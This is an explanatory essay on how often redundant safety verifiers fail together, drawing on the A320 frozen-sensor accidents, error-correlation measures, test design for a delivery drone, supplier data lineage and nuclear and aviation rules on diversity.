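Different models do better than copies in both comparisons, but far worse than the same number of independent models would. All the tasks were question answering, and most of the models were small or are now outdated. The results don't measure failure rates in physical systems, where a camera and a radar may differ much more than two models trained on similar text. They are still a reason for buyers to ask for evidence of independence when a supplier offers "three independent AI models" as a safeguard.

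### Two frozen sensors against one

Related verifiers can outvote a correct one even when none of them is a learned component. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains that the crew was checking the leased aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand.

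An A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally prevent this. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two of the bureau's investigators, describes how this protection failed. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze while the aircraft was cruising, and both sensors stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees according to Code7700, an aviation website that draws on the bureau's final report. These readings were normal for cruising, and the crew didn't notice that they had stopped changing.

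Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection and waited for it to activate, but it never did because two sensors still indicated a safe angle. A separate stall warning sounded at about the right moment, which shows that the third sensor was working. The captain increased thrust and lowered the nose, but then lost control.

Two wrong sensors could prevail over the third because of how the computers compare readings. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes the rule for the A321, a longer aircraft of the same family. The computers average the three readings and reject any sensor that differs from the average by more than a set amount. If they have not rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, they use only those two in their calculations.

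Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4 degrees while sensor 3 correctly measures 10. The average is 6, so the correct reading is 4 degrees from the average, while the wrong ones are only 2 degrees from it. Whenever two of the three sensors are stuck at the same value, the working sensor is twice as far from the average as they are, so it is the first at risk of rejection.

The BFU report describes an A321 climbing over northern Spain in November 2014 with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. As the aircraft flew faster, the angle at which the stall protection activates fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings, so the protection pushed the nose down when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and the computers rejected the working sensor. To stay level, the crew had to keep pulling on the control stick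 until they switched off the unit that carried one of the frozen readings, as technicians on the ground had advised. They landed safely. In 2008, the protection had instead failed to act when the crew needed it.

Two angle-of-attack sensors that freeze during steady flight will almost always agree, because both were measuring the same angle when they stuck. Their agreement is no evidence that either is right. A better sign of the fault is that the readings stop changing. A real angle of attack changes when an aircraft slows or descends, but the frozen readings in 2014 stayed constant for about an hour and a half.

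The faulty sensors were only one cause of the 2008 crash. David and Sartorius report that the pilots had no training for such flights and improvised the test at a low altitude. When the captain tried to recover, he left the tail surface that controls pitch set fully nose-up and did not reduce thrust for long enough. With working sensors, however, the protection should have acted before the aircraft came so close to a stall.

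### What agreement and disagreement are still worth

Agreement between verifiers is strong evidence that an answer is correct when they tend to make different mistakes, particularly if there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose two verifiers sort objects into ten categories and each errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong categories, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 730 cases.

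Now suppose the two verifiers are related, so that both are wrong in 5% of cases and choose the same wrong category in 60% of those. An agreed answer is then wrong 3.4% of the time, which is about 25 times the rate with independent errors but still well below the 10% for a single verifier. When the only verdicts are "clear" and "not clear", two wrong verifiers always agree, so the benefit of having many possible answers disappears.

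Disagreement between verifiers is informative even when they are closely related, because one of them must be wrong. Suppose two verifiers share the blanket problem and each also independently blocks 2% of empty yards. If both answer "clear", the chance that the yard is occupied is about 1 in 88,000. If the first answers "clear" and the second "not clear", the chance is about 1 in 220, or 400 times as high. More than 99% of these disagreements are false alarms, but each leads only to a wasted trip or a second look. A shared fault limits what disagreement can reveal, because the verifiers still agree when the blanket causes both to make the same mistake.

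Using disagreement as an alarm also depends on the verifiers reaching their verdicts separately. When Fortuna and Bertalanič's models read each other's answers, most of their disagreement disappeared, but they did not become much more accurate. A company that lets its verifiers see each other's answers should at least record their original verdicts first.

### Majority vote or veto

A majority vote allows the drop even if one verifier rejects it, while a veto rule blocks the drop if any verifier rejects it. Which rule is safer, and by how much, depends on which verifiers share a fault. The table compares the two rules for three verifiers that each pass 1% of occupied yards and block 2% of empty ones, with false rejections independent across verifiers.

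| Situation | Dangerous drops per million occupied yards, majority | Dangerous drops per million occupied yards, veto |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts are independent | 298 | 1 |
| All three share the blanket problem | 1,242 | 1,001 |
| Two share it and the third does not | 1,259 | 11 |

If the shared cause affects every verifier, a veto is only slightly safer than a majority vote, because no verifier is left to reject the action. If one verifier is unaffected, the veto makes the drone more than 100 times safer, while a majority vote overrules the one correct verdict, just as the two frozen sensors outvoted the third.

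The veto wrongly rejects 5.9% of empty yards, compared with 0.12% for the majority vote. In 100,000 deliveries, 99,000 of them to empty yards, the veto would waste about 5,800 trips and the majority vote about 120. A single faulty verifier that always returns "not clear" would also stop every delivery. The company could reduce the waste by taking a second picture from another angle before the drone gives up, but the dissenting verifier would occasionally miss a person in the second picture whom it had spotted in the first.

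A veto is practical for the drone because the drone can keep the parcel and fly home. An aircraft in flight cannot respond to disagreement by doing nothing, since its computers must either use some value for the angle of attack or manage without one. The crew over Spain regained normal handling after the computers switched to a mode without the faulty protection. On flight 888T, the computers also switched to a simpler mode shortly after the stall warning, but that mode had no automatic trim, and the captain did not correct the nose-up setting that remained.

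## How to measure the errors that verifiers share

To find out how often two verifiers fail together, a buyer has to run both on the same demands and record each pair of verdicts.

### Four counts

Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), trained several classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits from the public MNIST collection and tested them on 10,000 others. One was a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images. Another was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The published rates correspond to these counts:

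| | Forest right | Forest wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 9,680 | 211 | 9,891 |
| Network wrong | 27 | 82 | 109 |
| Total | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

Call the network A and the forest B. The table gives four measures of how their errors relate:

- Raw agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Here it is 97.6%.
- The joint failure rate is the share on which both are wrong, 0.82%. If A and B failed independently, it would be 0.0109 × 0.0293, or about 3 images in 10,000 instead of 82.
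- The chance that B fails given that A has failed is 82/109, or 75%. B's error rate over all images is only 2.9%.
- The correlation φ compares the joint failure rate with the independent figure:

φ = (joint failure − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. The value of φ is 0.45, where 0 would mean independence. It can reach 1 only when the failure rates are equal, so even if the forest had repeated all 109 of the network's errors, φ would have been only 0.60.

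The third measure depends on which model's errors it starts from, because the network repeats only 28% of the forest's errors. If B checks A, the company needs to know how likely B is to fail when A has failed.

Raw agreement is nearly useless for measuring shared errors when both verifiers are usually right. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would agree on 96.0% of the images, only 1.6 percentage points less than the 97.6% observed. Two verifiers that each err once in 1,000 demands agree at least 99.8% of the time, even if they never fail together.

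### From correlation to joint failure

If both verifiers fail with the same probability *p*, the definition of φ becomes

φ = (joint failure − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and solving for joint failure gives

joint failure = p² + φp(1 − p)

The table applies this to two verifiers that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

| φ | Joint failures per million demands | Chance that B fails if A has failed | Raw agreement |
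|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 99.80% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% | 99.80% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% | 99.80% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10.1% | 99.82% |
| 0.5 | 501 | 50% | 99.90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A correlation (φ) of 0.1, which most fields would consider weak, makes joint failures here about 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence. Even a φ that rounds to 0.00 allows up to six joint failures per million, compared with one under independence. A small measured correlation therefore does not justify multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both verifiers fail.

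Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, point out that for rare errors φ is approximately the chance that one sensor errs given that the other has. If two verifiers have a φ of 0.1, the second misses about a tenth of the first one's errors. The second verifier is useful, but its errors are far from independent of the first one's.

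Berk and colleagues worked through a more extreme case, with three identical car sensors that take a majority vote 20 times a second. Each sensor makes one dangerous error in 10 million hours. A correlation of only 0.00001 between their errors raises the rate of wrong majority votes about seven million times, from 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. That rate is still about 30,000 times lower than the error rate of a single sensor. These correlations were assumed for the calculation, so they don't indicate how closely real sensors' errors are related.

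### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers who compare classifiers often use a chance-corrected measure in place of φ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement, p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), is how often two classifiers with accuracies p_A and p_B would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent. For the network and the forest, κ is (97.6 − 96.0)/(100 − 96.0), or about 0.40. When the two failure rates are equal, κ equals φ, so the formula for joint failure works with either.

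With a small test set, κ can differ from zero by chance. Geirhos and colleagues warn that a widely used formula for κ's confidence interval is wrong, so they simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers to see how large κ gets by chance.

Error consistency looks only at whether each answer is right. If one verifier calls a cyclist a tree and the other calls him a lamp post, it counts as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that counts it as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities:

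observed agreement = average over all inputs of Σ P_A(answer) × P_B(answer)

To calculate the expected agreement, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models. Each gives the right answer the probability it gives right answers on average, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong answers. CAPA then applies the same correction as κ. If only two answers are possible and the models give no probabilities, CAPA equals κ.

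Using probabilities avoids treating 49% and 51% as opposite verdicts. However, under the formula, two identical copies of a model that always splits its answer 51 to 49 score close to zero. A drone acts on the final verdict, so its owner should calculate joint failure from verdicts at the threshold the drone will use. CAPA is more useful for comparing models in general. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, in line with the results of Kim and colleagues.

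### Measured dependence in perception

Machida also compared the network with other classifiers on the same 10,000 digits. The last three columns follow from the published rates.

| Second classifier | Its own errors | Both wrong (expected if independent) | Share of the network's 109 errors it repeats | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 (3.2) | 75% | 0.45 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 (3.2) | 67% | 0.40 |
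| Network without convolution | 155 | 56 (1.7) | 51% | 0.42 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 (1.0) | 42% | 0.46 |
| Same network, image shifted by two pixels | 393 | 70 (4.3) | 64% | 0.33 |

The forest and the support vector machine work quite differently from a neural network, but their errors correlate with the network's about as strongly as another network's errors do. The deeper network repeats the fewest of the original network's errors mainly because it makes the fewest errors overall.

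A majority vote among the network, the forest and the support vector machine did worse than the network alone. At least two of the three were wrong on 193 images, while the network was wrong on 109. If the three had failed independently, at least two would have been wrong on only about 15. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. For Machida's three classifiers, it is about 18% when the gain is measured from their average accuracy.

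Requiring all three classifiers to agree would be a better safeguard. At most 66 wrong answers would get through, but the system would also hold back 373 images that at least one classifier got right. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) extends Machida's counts from whole images to individual objects. Counting objects matters for a car because two detectors that each find nine of the ten people in a picture may miss the same person or different people.

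The network misclassified 130 of 2,520 photographs of Belgian traffic signs, and the forest repeated 114 of those errors. These are small classifiers on easy tasks by present standards, so the exact values will not carry over to a modern detector.

Among the larger networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, the highest κ was 0.79, between two networks with 18 and 121 layers, connected in different ways. People erred on different images than the networks did. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.07 between a standard network and human observers, compared with 0.33 between one person and another.

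That is encouraging for human review, but the pictures were artificial and people saw each for only a fifth of a second. Goel and colleagues also cite later evidence that networks trained on more data make errors more like people's.

Sensors of different types are harder to compare, because they don't always observe the same things. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that overlap only partly and whose performance changes with the surroundings. A camera and a radar may back each other up straight ahead in daylight but not at the side of the car at night. Testers must first decide which objects both sensors should detect, then calculate a separate joint failure rate for each set of conditions.

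*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement between camera and lidar detectors object by object and relates it to each object's attributes. This can show where one sensor makes up for the other, but counting the cases where both detectors fail still requires a reliable list of the objects that were present.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have long summarised shared hardware failures in one number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause which also disables its twin. If each unit fails with probability *p*, then

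joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers failures that coincide by chance. In the earlier example, where a blanket hid a sleeping person from every verifier, β was 0.1. When failures are rare, β, φ and the probability that B fails given that A has failed are nearly equal.

For hardware, engineers often choose β with a table or a scoring questionnaire, such as the one in IEC 61508, and typically get a value between 1% and 10%. The questions cover factors such as the separation of the two units' cables, protection from heat and vibration, and maintenance. Two neural networks could score perfectly on these questions and still miss the same person, because their shared errors come from training data, labels and hard images. For two copies of one network that receive the same image, β for wrong answers is 100%, even if they run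 on separate computers.

The model behind β also fits trained classifiers poorly. It assumes identical units with equal failure rates, but the errors that the network and the forest share make up 75% of one's errors and 28% of the other's. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit, but in Machida's test the network correctly classified 104 of the 170 digits that both the forest and the support vector machine got wrong.

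Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that adding a second, separately developed version of a conventional program makes failures ten to a hundred times rarer on average. That corresponds to a β of 1% to 10%, the same range as for hardware. The classifiers above did much worse, so a buyer needs a β value measured on the actual pair.

### Tests that a buyer can afford

Proving independence at very low failure rates takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Finding out whether two verifiers share many errors takes far less, because

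joint failure = A's failure rate × chance that B fails given that A has failed

The company needs A's failure rate in any case. To estimate how often B also fails when A does, it can collect cases that A got wrong and run B only on those. It must find these cases without using B, because B would look perfect on a collection of errors that it had exposed.

A's errors are rare in ordinary operation, so testers should seek out hard conditions and correct for this afterwards. Berk and colleagues calculate a sensor's average error rate by weighting its rate in each kind of weather by how often that weather occurs. The same calculation works for joint failures. A team can do half its tests in snow even if it snows on only 5% of days, as long as it gives the snow results a weight of 5%.

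In the drone example, the camera network (A) wrongly answers "clear" for 20 people in 100,000 deliveries, 5 of them standing or walking and 15 lying down. The verifier (B) is a second network with the same error rates. The company photographs 19,000 people standing or walking in yards and 2,000 lying down. A misses 50 of the first group and 300 of the second, and the company then runs B on those 350 pictures.

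| Posture | A's misses shown to B | B also misses | A's misses per 100,000 deliveries | Joint misses per 100,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 50 | 2 (4%) | 5 | 0.2 |
| Lying down | 300 | 90 (30%) | 15 | 4.5 |
| Total | 350 | 92 | 20 | 4.7 |

In real deliveries, B therefore misses 4.7 of every 20 people whom A misses, or about 24%, and φ is about 0.23. Collecting 350 of A's misses from ordinary deliveries would have taken 1.75 million flights.

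The 4.7 joint misses are about twice the 2.3 expected if posture were the only shared difficulty, so the networks probably share another difficulty, perhaps hedges or dark clothing. Engineers can look for it in the 90 pictures of people lying down whom both networks missed.

The company should report an upper limit as well as the estimate. At 97.5% confidence, B's miss rate on such cases is at most 13.7% for people standing or walking and 35.5% for people lying down. The two limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and they give at most 6.0 joint misses per 100,000 deliveries. This calculation treats A's rates as known exactly, so a full analysis would give a somewhat higher limit.

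Small samples put only very weak limits on the rate of shared errors. In Machida's traffic-sign test, the network without convolution correctly classified all three stop signs that the main network got wrong. That result is compatible with the second network repeating up to 63% of such errors.

The 350 pictures must also show different scenes. Berk and colleagues note that sensor errors tend to persist from one measurement to the next because the cause, such as a low sun, lasts for several seconds. If both networks miss the same person in 40 consecutive frames, the 40 misses count as one joint failure.

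Some causes of shared errors are so rare that engineers create them in tests instead of waiting for them to occur. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and provides a toolkit for injecting them into recorded data. It finds the usual assumption of independent faults reasonable for a single environmental disturbance, such as sunlight that blinds the camera but not the radar. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. Tests should therefore include combinations of faults, which a detector designed for single faults may miss.

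Engineers can plant label errors in the same way. They might relabel every cyclist as background in a copy of one supplier's data, retrain every network that uses that data, and count how many of A's new errors B catches. Such experiments measure how often both verifiers fail once the fault is present. To estimate how often the fault occurs, the company needs other evidence, such as maintenance records or an audit of the labels.

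### What can spoil the measurement

Wrong reference labels can make independent verifiers appear to share errors. Suppose two verifiers each err independently once in 1,000 demands, and one label in 1,000 is wrong. Whenever both verifiers are right and the label is wrong, the test records a joint failure. The measured error correlation φ is then about 0.5, although the true value is zero.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines a group of networks that vote on where the cars are in lidar data from KITTI, a public set of street recordings. Of the detections that the system accepted but that were wrong according to the labels, 1,536 matched no labelled object even loosely. Some may be real cars that nobody labelled, but the study did not measure how many.

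Label errors can also hide joint failures, for example when the test labels repeat the training labels' mistake about wheelchair users. People who did not label the training data should therefore re-examine a sample of ordinary cases as well as every apparent joint failure.

Field tests often have no reference labels. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) proposes a statistical model that estimates reliability from redundant sensors instead. Such a method must assume something about shared errors, because comparing sensors cannot reveal an object that all of them missed.

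Suppliers can tune their products to a public benchmark until both handle its hard cases, and the measured joint failure rate will then be lower than the rate in real yards. The same can happen with a private test if the company sends both suppliers the pictures that their networks missed. The company can share some of these failures to help the suppliers improve, but it then needs new pictures for the next measurement.

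Even a sound measurement of shared errors may no longer hold after a component is updated. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right, nearly half of its roughly 1,700 errors. They warn that retraining a car's camera network could similarly remove its ability to compensate for a weakness in the lidar. They did not test this, but the camera network's average accuracy would not reveal such a loss.

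Joint failures can also become more frequent in a new place even if the networks don't change. In the seaside town from the earlier example, many more of the people in the yards are lying down. With the miss rates measured above, φ would rise only from 0.23 to 0.26, but joint misses would rise from 4.7 to about 23 per 100,000 deliveries. The company can recalculate for a new mix of postures without more tests, but it has to test again if the town has conditions that its pictures didn't cover, such as beach towels that hide part of a person.

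## How to obtain verifiers that differ

A buyer can require by contract that the verifier be built differently from the component it will check, for example by another company or with another kind of network. But adding the verifier improves safety only if it and the component make different errors, and no supplier can promise that without testing them together. The buyer can use differences in construction to choose which verifiers to test.

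### Which differences remove which errors

Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in a trained model. The family of models may be unable to express the right answer. The training set is only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. The training algorithm may not find the best solution for that sample. Changing the architecture affects the first source, and changing the data affects the second. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made during training, mainly affects the third.

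All three errors are distances from a target, which in practice comes from the labels. A new architecture or seed therefore doesn't help if the labels are wrong, as with the wheelchair users marked "other". Somebody has to correct the labels or the specification behind them. If the sensor never recorded the person, only another sensor will help.

| Difference between component and verifier | Shared errors it can remove | What often stays shared |
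|---|---|---|
| A sensor that uses other physics | Objects that the first sensor cannot pick up | Weather that affects both sensors, and the specification |
| Another formulation of the task | Dangers that don't fit the first question | The image |
| Another specification | Missing or wrong requirements | Assumptions that both writers take for granted |
| Other data and labels | Gaps in one collection, and one team's labelling mistakes | Scenes that are hard for any camera |
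| Another architecture | Limits of one family of models | Data, labels, specification and sensor |
| Another supplier or random seed | Accidents of one training run | Possibly everything else |

This order is a judgement, because none of the experiments described so far compared all six differences on one task. A well-chosen difference low in the table may help more than a badly chosen one at the top.

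The argument for using another sensor rests mostly on physics. The closest measurement comes from Gottschalk and colleagues, who showed each network the same object from a different angle but did not test different sensors.

The drone's verifier could also use a different formulation of the task, checking whether the whole drop zone is clear ground while the component checks whether it contains a person. The component might miss a child under a blanket, but the verifier may still reject the zone because the blanket doesn't look like lawn. This verifier needs to recognise only a few safe surfaces, not every kind of danger, but it will also reject yards with a garden hose or a forgotten toy. Reactor designers have long used this kind of difference, but their experience doesn't show how often two learned components with different tasks fail together.

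Evidence on separate specifications is limited and mixed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for their students' shared faults, but Ron and colleagues blamed it for most of their coding agents' shared errors. Neither experiment tried a second specification, which might have helped the coding agents but done little for the students.

The methods lower in the table have been measured better, but the results are mostly discouraging. Gottschalk and colleagues found that new training data helped noticeably for their image classifiers, while a new architecture hardly helped. They did not test separately written labelling rules, so the value of a second labelling team remains unmeasured. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies shared fewer errors than models from the same company, but still shared many.

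Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) sort these options into two groups in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards*. In function-level diversity, the components have different inputs and intended functions. In design-level diversity, they use different models and training data and come from different teams. Morikawa and Matsubara would accept either as a basis for redundancy. The measurements above are a reason to prefer function-level diversity where the buyer can afford it.

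### Different suppliers with the same ancestors

Suppose two companies, one in Canada and one in Korea, each offer the drone company a camera network that detects people. They have never been in contact, and their networks have different architectures. Their histories, invented here, might look like this:

| | Canadian supplier | Korean supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A published image model | A smaller model trained to imitate the same published model |
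| Real images | A public set of aerial photographs | The same public set, plus the company's own flights |
| Labels | A contractor | The same contractor, under the same instructions |
| Simulated images | Simulator A | Simulator B, with the same purchased catalogue of human figures |

The Korean network has a different architecture from the published model, so it cannot contain that model's weights. But its starting point was trained on that model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the public photographs show nobody lying down, both suppliers lack those examples unless the Korean company's own flights provide them. If the contractor's staff outline people on the grass only when the head is visible, both networks will learn that rule. If the purchased catalogue has no wheelchair users, neither simulator will show one.

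Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that a second language model used as a judge often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. They develop a competing design and don't measure joint failures to support this claim, but it agrees with the correlations between language models described earlier.

A shared simulator can also hide faults from both suppliers during testing. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their self-driving golf cart in a laboratory, they put a panel in front of it with a picture of a car printed on it. The detector rarely detected the car and often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the car, which had not happened in simulation. Two suppliers who relied on the same simulator could both miss such a problem and then present their matching test results as separate evidence.

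The buyer can look for common ancestors only if it knows where each product came from. The contract should therefore require every supplier to disclose:

- the name and version of any pretrained model, including models that produced labels or whose answers the product learned to imitate;
- each training data set, with its version and its approximate share of the images;
- who labelled the images, and the written instructions they followed;
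- the simulators and the catalogues of objects used in them;
- the test sets on which the supplier tuned its product;
- any later change to these, before the update arrives.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators raise similar questions in early talks with developers, including how an applicant selected and labelled its data and what documentation and audit access the authority needs. A supplier that regards its data sources as trade secrets could give them to an independent assessor, who would compare the two lists of sources and report only the overlaps.

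Disclosure has limits because a supplier may not know what its pretrained model was trained on if the model's publisher never said, and because two products with no ancestor in common can still fail together on hard scenes. Buyers can use any overlap they find to decide what to test for, but they still need to test if they find none.

### What aircraft and reactors do

Buyers of conventional safety equipment have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and writes that engineers use it more as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow.

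The best-known case is the Airbus A320, which has two types of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors (Brière and Traverse, 1993). Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them, and the two channels run different software. Airbus therefore had to pay for four software packages and must maintain them all. The design protects against a fault in any one package or processor. It did not help on flight 888T, the A320 that crashed near Perpignan, because two frozen sensors no longer measured the angle of attack and dissimilar computers could not supply the missing measurement.

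Boeing made a different choice for the 777. Each of its three primary flight computers has three lanes with different processors, as the Boeing engineer Yeh explained in 1996. The lanes run the same source code, translated by different compilers. This protects against faults in processors and compilers, and Boeing had to develop only one program, but an error in that program is present in all nine lanes. Boeing's supplier reportedly began with separate software teams but abandoned that approach because the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. The 777 also has a simpler mode in which the pilots' commands bypass the primary computers.

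The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to know how much diversity is enough. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* had sorted diversity into six kinds: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Plant owners found the method hard to apply and typically concluded that human diversity, meaning different people doing the work, was the kind they could use with the least regulatory uncertainty. That is close to relying on separate teams alone, which did not prevent shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

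The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) addresses the question by examining past practice at reactors and in other industries. It sets out three strategies, grouped by the technologies the two systems use.

| Strategy | Difference in technology | Example | What can stay shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fundamentally different technologies | Sizewell, UK: a microprocessor system backed by an analogue one | Wrong assumptions about the accident |
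| B | Different approaches within one technology | Olkiluoto, Finland: processors backed by programmable logic chips | The above, and weaknesses common to digital design |
| C | Different architectures within one approach | Two brands of microprocessor, as in some flight controls | The above, and weaknesses common to processors and their software |

The last column is an inference from the designs. In all three strategies, the two systems differ not only in technology but also in their functions or control logic, their design organisations and the signals they use. For example, one system might respond to rising pressure and the other to rising temperature, so that each would detect the same accident through a different physical effect.

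That matters for learned components because the hardware part of the scheme transfers poorly to them. A company could run one trained network on a processor and on a programmable logic chip, and call the pair Strategy B. Apart from small rounding differences, the two would give the same answers and fail to detect the same people. The use of different signals and functions does transfer, and these occupy the top rows of the ranking above.

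According to the NRC document, nobody can prove mathematically that deliberate diversity makes two systems fail independently, or calculate how much a given kind of diversity helps. Its strategies are based on established practice and expert judgement. They are useful guidance on what competent engineers considered sufficient, but they cannot be used to derive a joint failure rate.

IEEE 1012, the main standard for verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, deals with a different kind of independence, that of the people who do the checking. It distinguishes three aspects:

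- *Technical independence* means that the reviewers did not help to develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget, so they cannot stop an inconvenient test by cutting its funding.

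Full independence of this kind requires paying a second organisation to learn the system from scratch. It protects the drone company against a manager who wants a test to pass because the launch date is near. But a team that is independent in all three senses may still judge the network by the supplier's labelled images, and it will then approve in good faith the same mistakes that the supplier did.

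### What the rules require

Few legally binding rules require dissimilar equipment, and the clearest come from nuclear law. Section 50.62 of the US nuclear regulations covers accidents in which a reactor should shut down but its normal shutdown system fails. Each pressurised-water reactor must have separate equipment that starts the emergency supply of cooling water and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the shutdown system and independent of it, from the sensor's output to the final actuation device. Because the requirement starts at the sensor's output, both systems may use the same sensor, and a faulty sensor could make both fail.

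Most of the detail is in guidance. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, guides the staff who evaluate whether a digital system has enough diversity to protect against hidden design defects. NRC staff have confirmed that it refers to NUREG/CR-7007. Neither document binds plant owners, who are bound only by laws, regulations, licences and orders. Both documents were written for conventional digital equipment. Grosvenor and colleagues report that a proposed 2026 rule for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation.

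Aviation is further along in writing rules for learned components, but the rules are still drafts. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025. EASA says the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says it covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation.

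EASA also issued Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper in June 2026. It extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no person present and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The concept paper is guidance that prepares for later rules, and its latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024.

Until the rules exist, authorities can write special conditions, which are requirements for a particular project or type of technology that the existing specifications don't cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions EASA's work on special conditions for large aeroplanes and on a learned system that detects other air traffic. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, has drafted a special condition for machine-learning systems because it considers the existing specifications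 for small aeroplanes inadequate. Once a special condition becomes part of an aircraft's certification, the applicant has to meet it.

The planned industry standard for learned components in aircraft is called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner, EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International, 2025) set a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues still describe it as a standard in development. Companies cannot yet claim to comply with it, and its requirements on independent verification could change.

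For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. It treats redundancy and monitoring as possible design measures but does not require any particular degree of dissimilarity.

The older functional-safety standards are more specific about independence and give developers an incentive to provide it. Morikawa and Matsubara interpret IEC 61508 as allowing a developer to treat a learned component as not safety-related if the developer places a sufficiently independent monitor beside it. The monitor then has to meet the safety requirements that would have applied to the component. Similarly, EASA's position is that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it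 can be trusted) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

In both cases, independence replaces other evidence about the component, so a false claim of independence does more damage than it would elsewhere. For a learned component, the claim has to cover data and labels as well as cables and power supplies. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous errors by three or more learned components might count as a "safe fault", needing no further measures, if the components work independently. The shared errors measured in image classifiers and coding agents make that condition hard to satisfy.

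### Buying a verifier for the drone

The drone company begins by writing down the dangerous error, which is that the component calls a yard clear when a person is in it. The company then requires the verifier to reject such yards and limits how many empty yards it may reject. "The verifier shall detect people accurately" would be a worse requirement, because the verifier would get equal credit for detecting people whom the component already detects.

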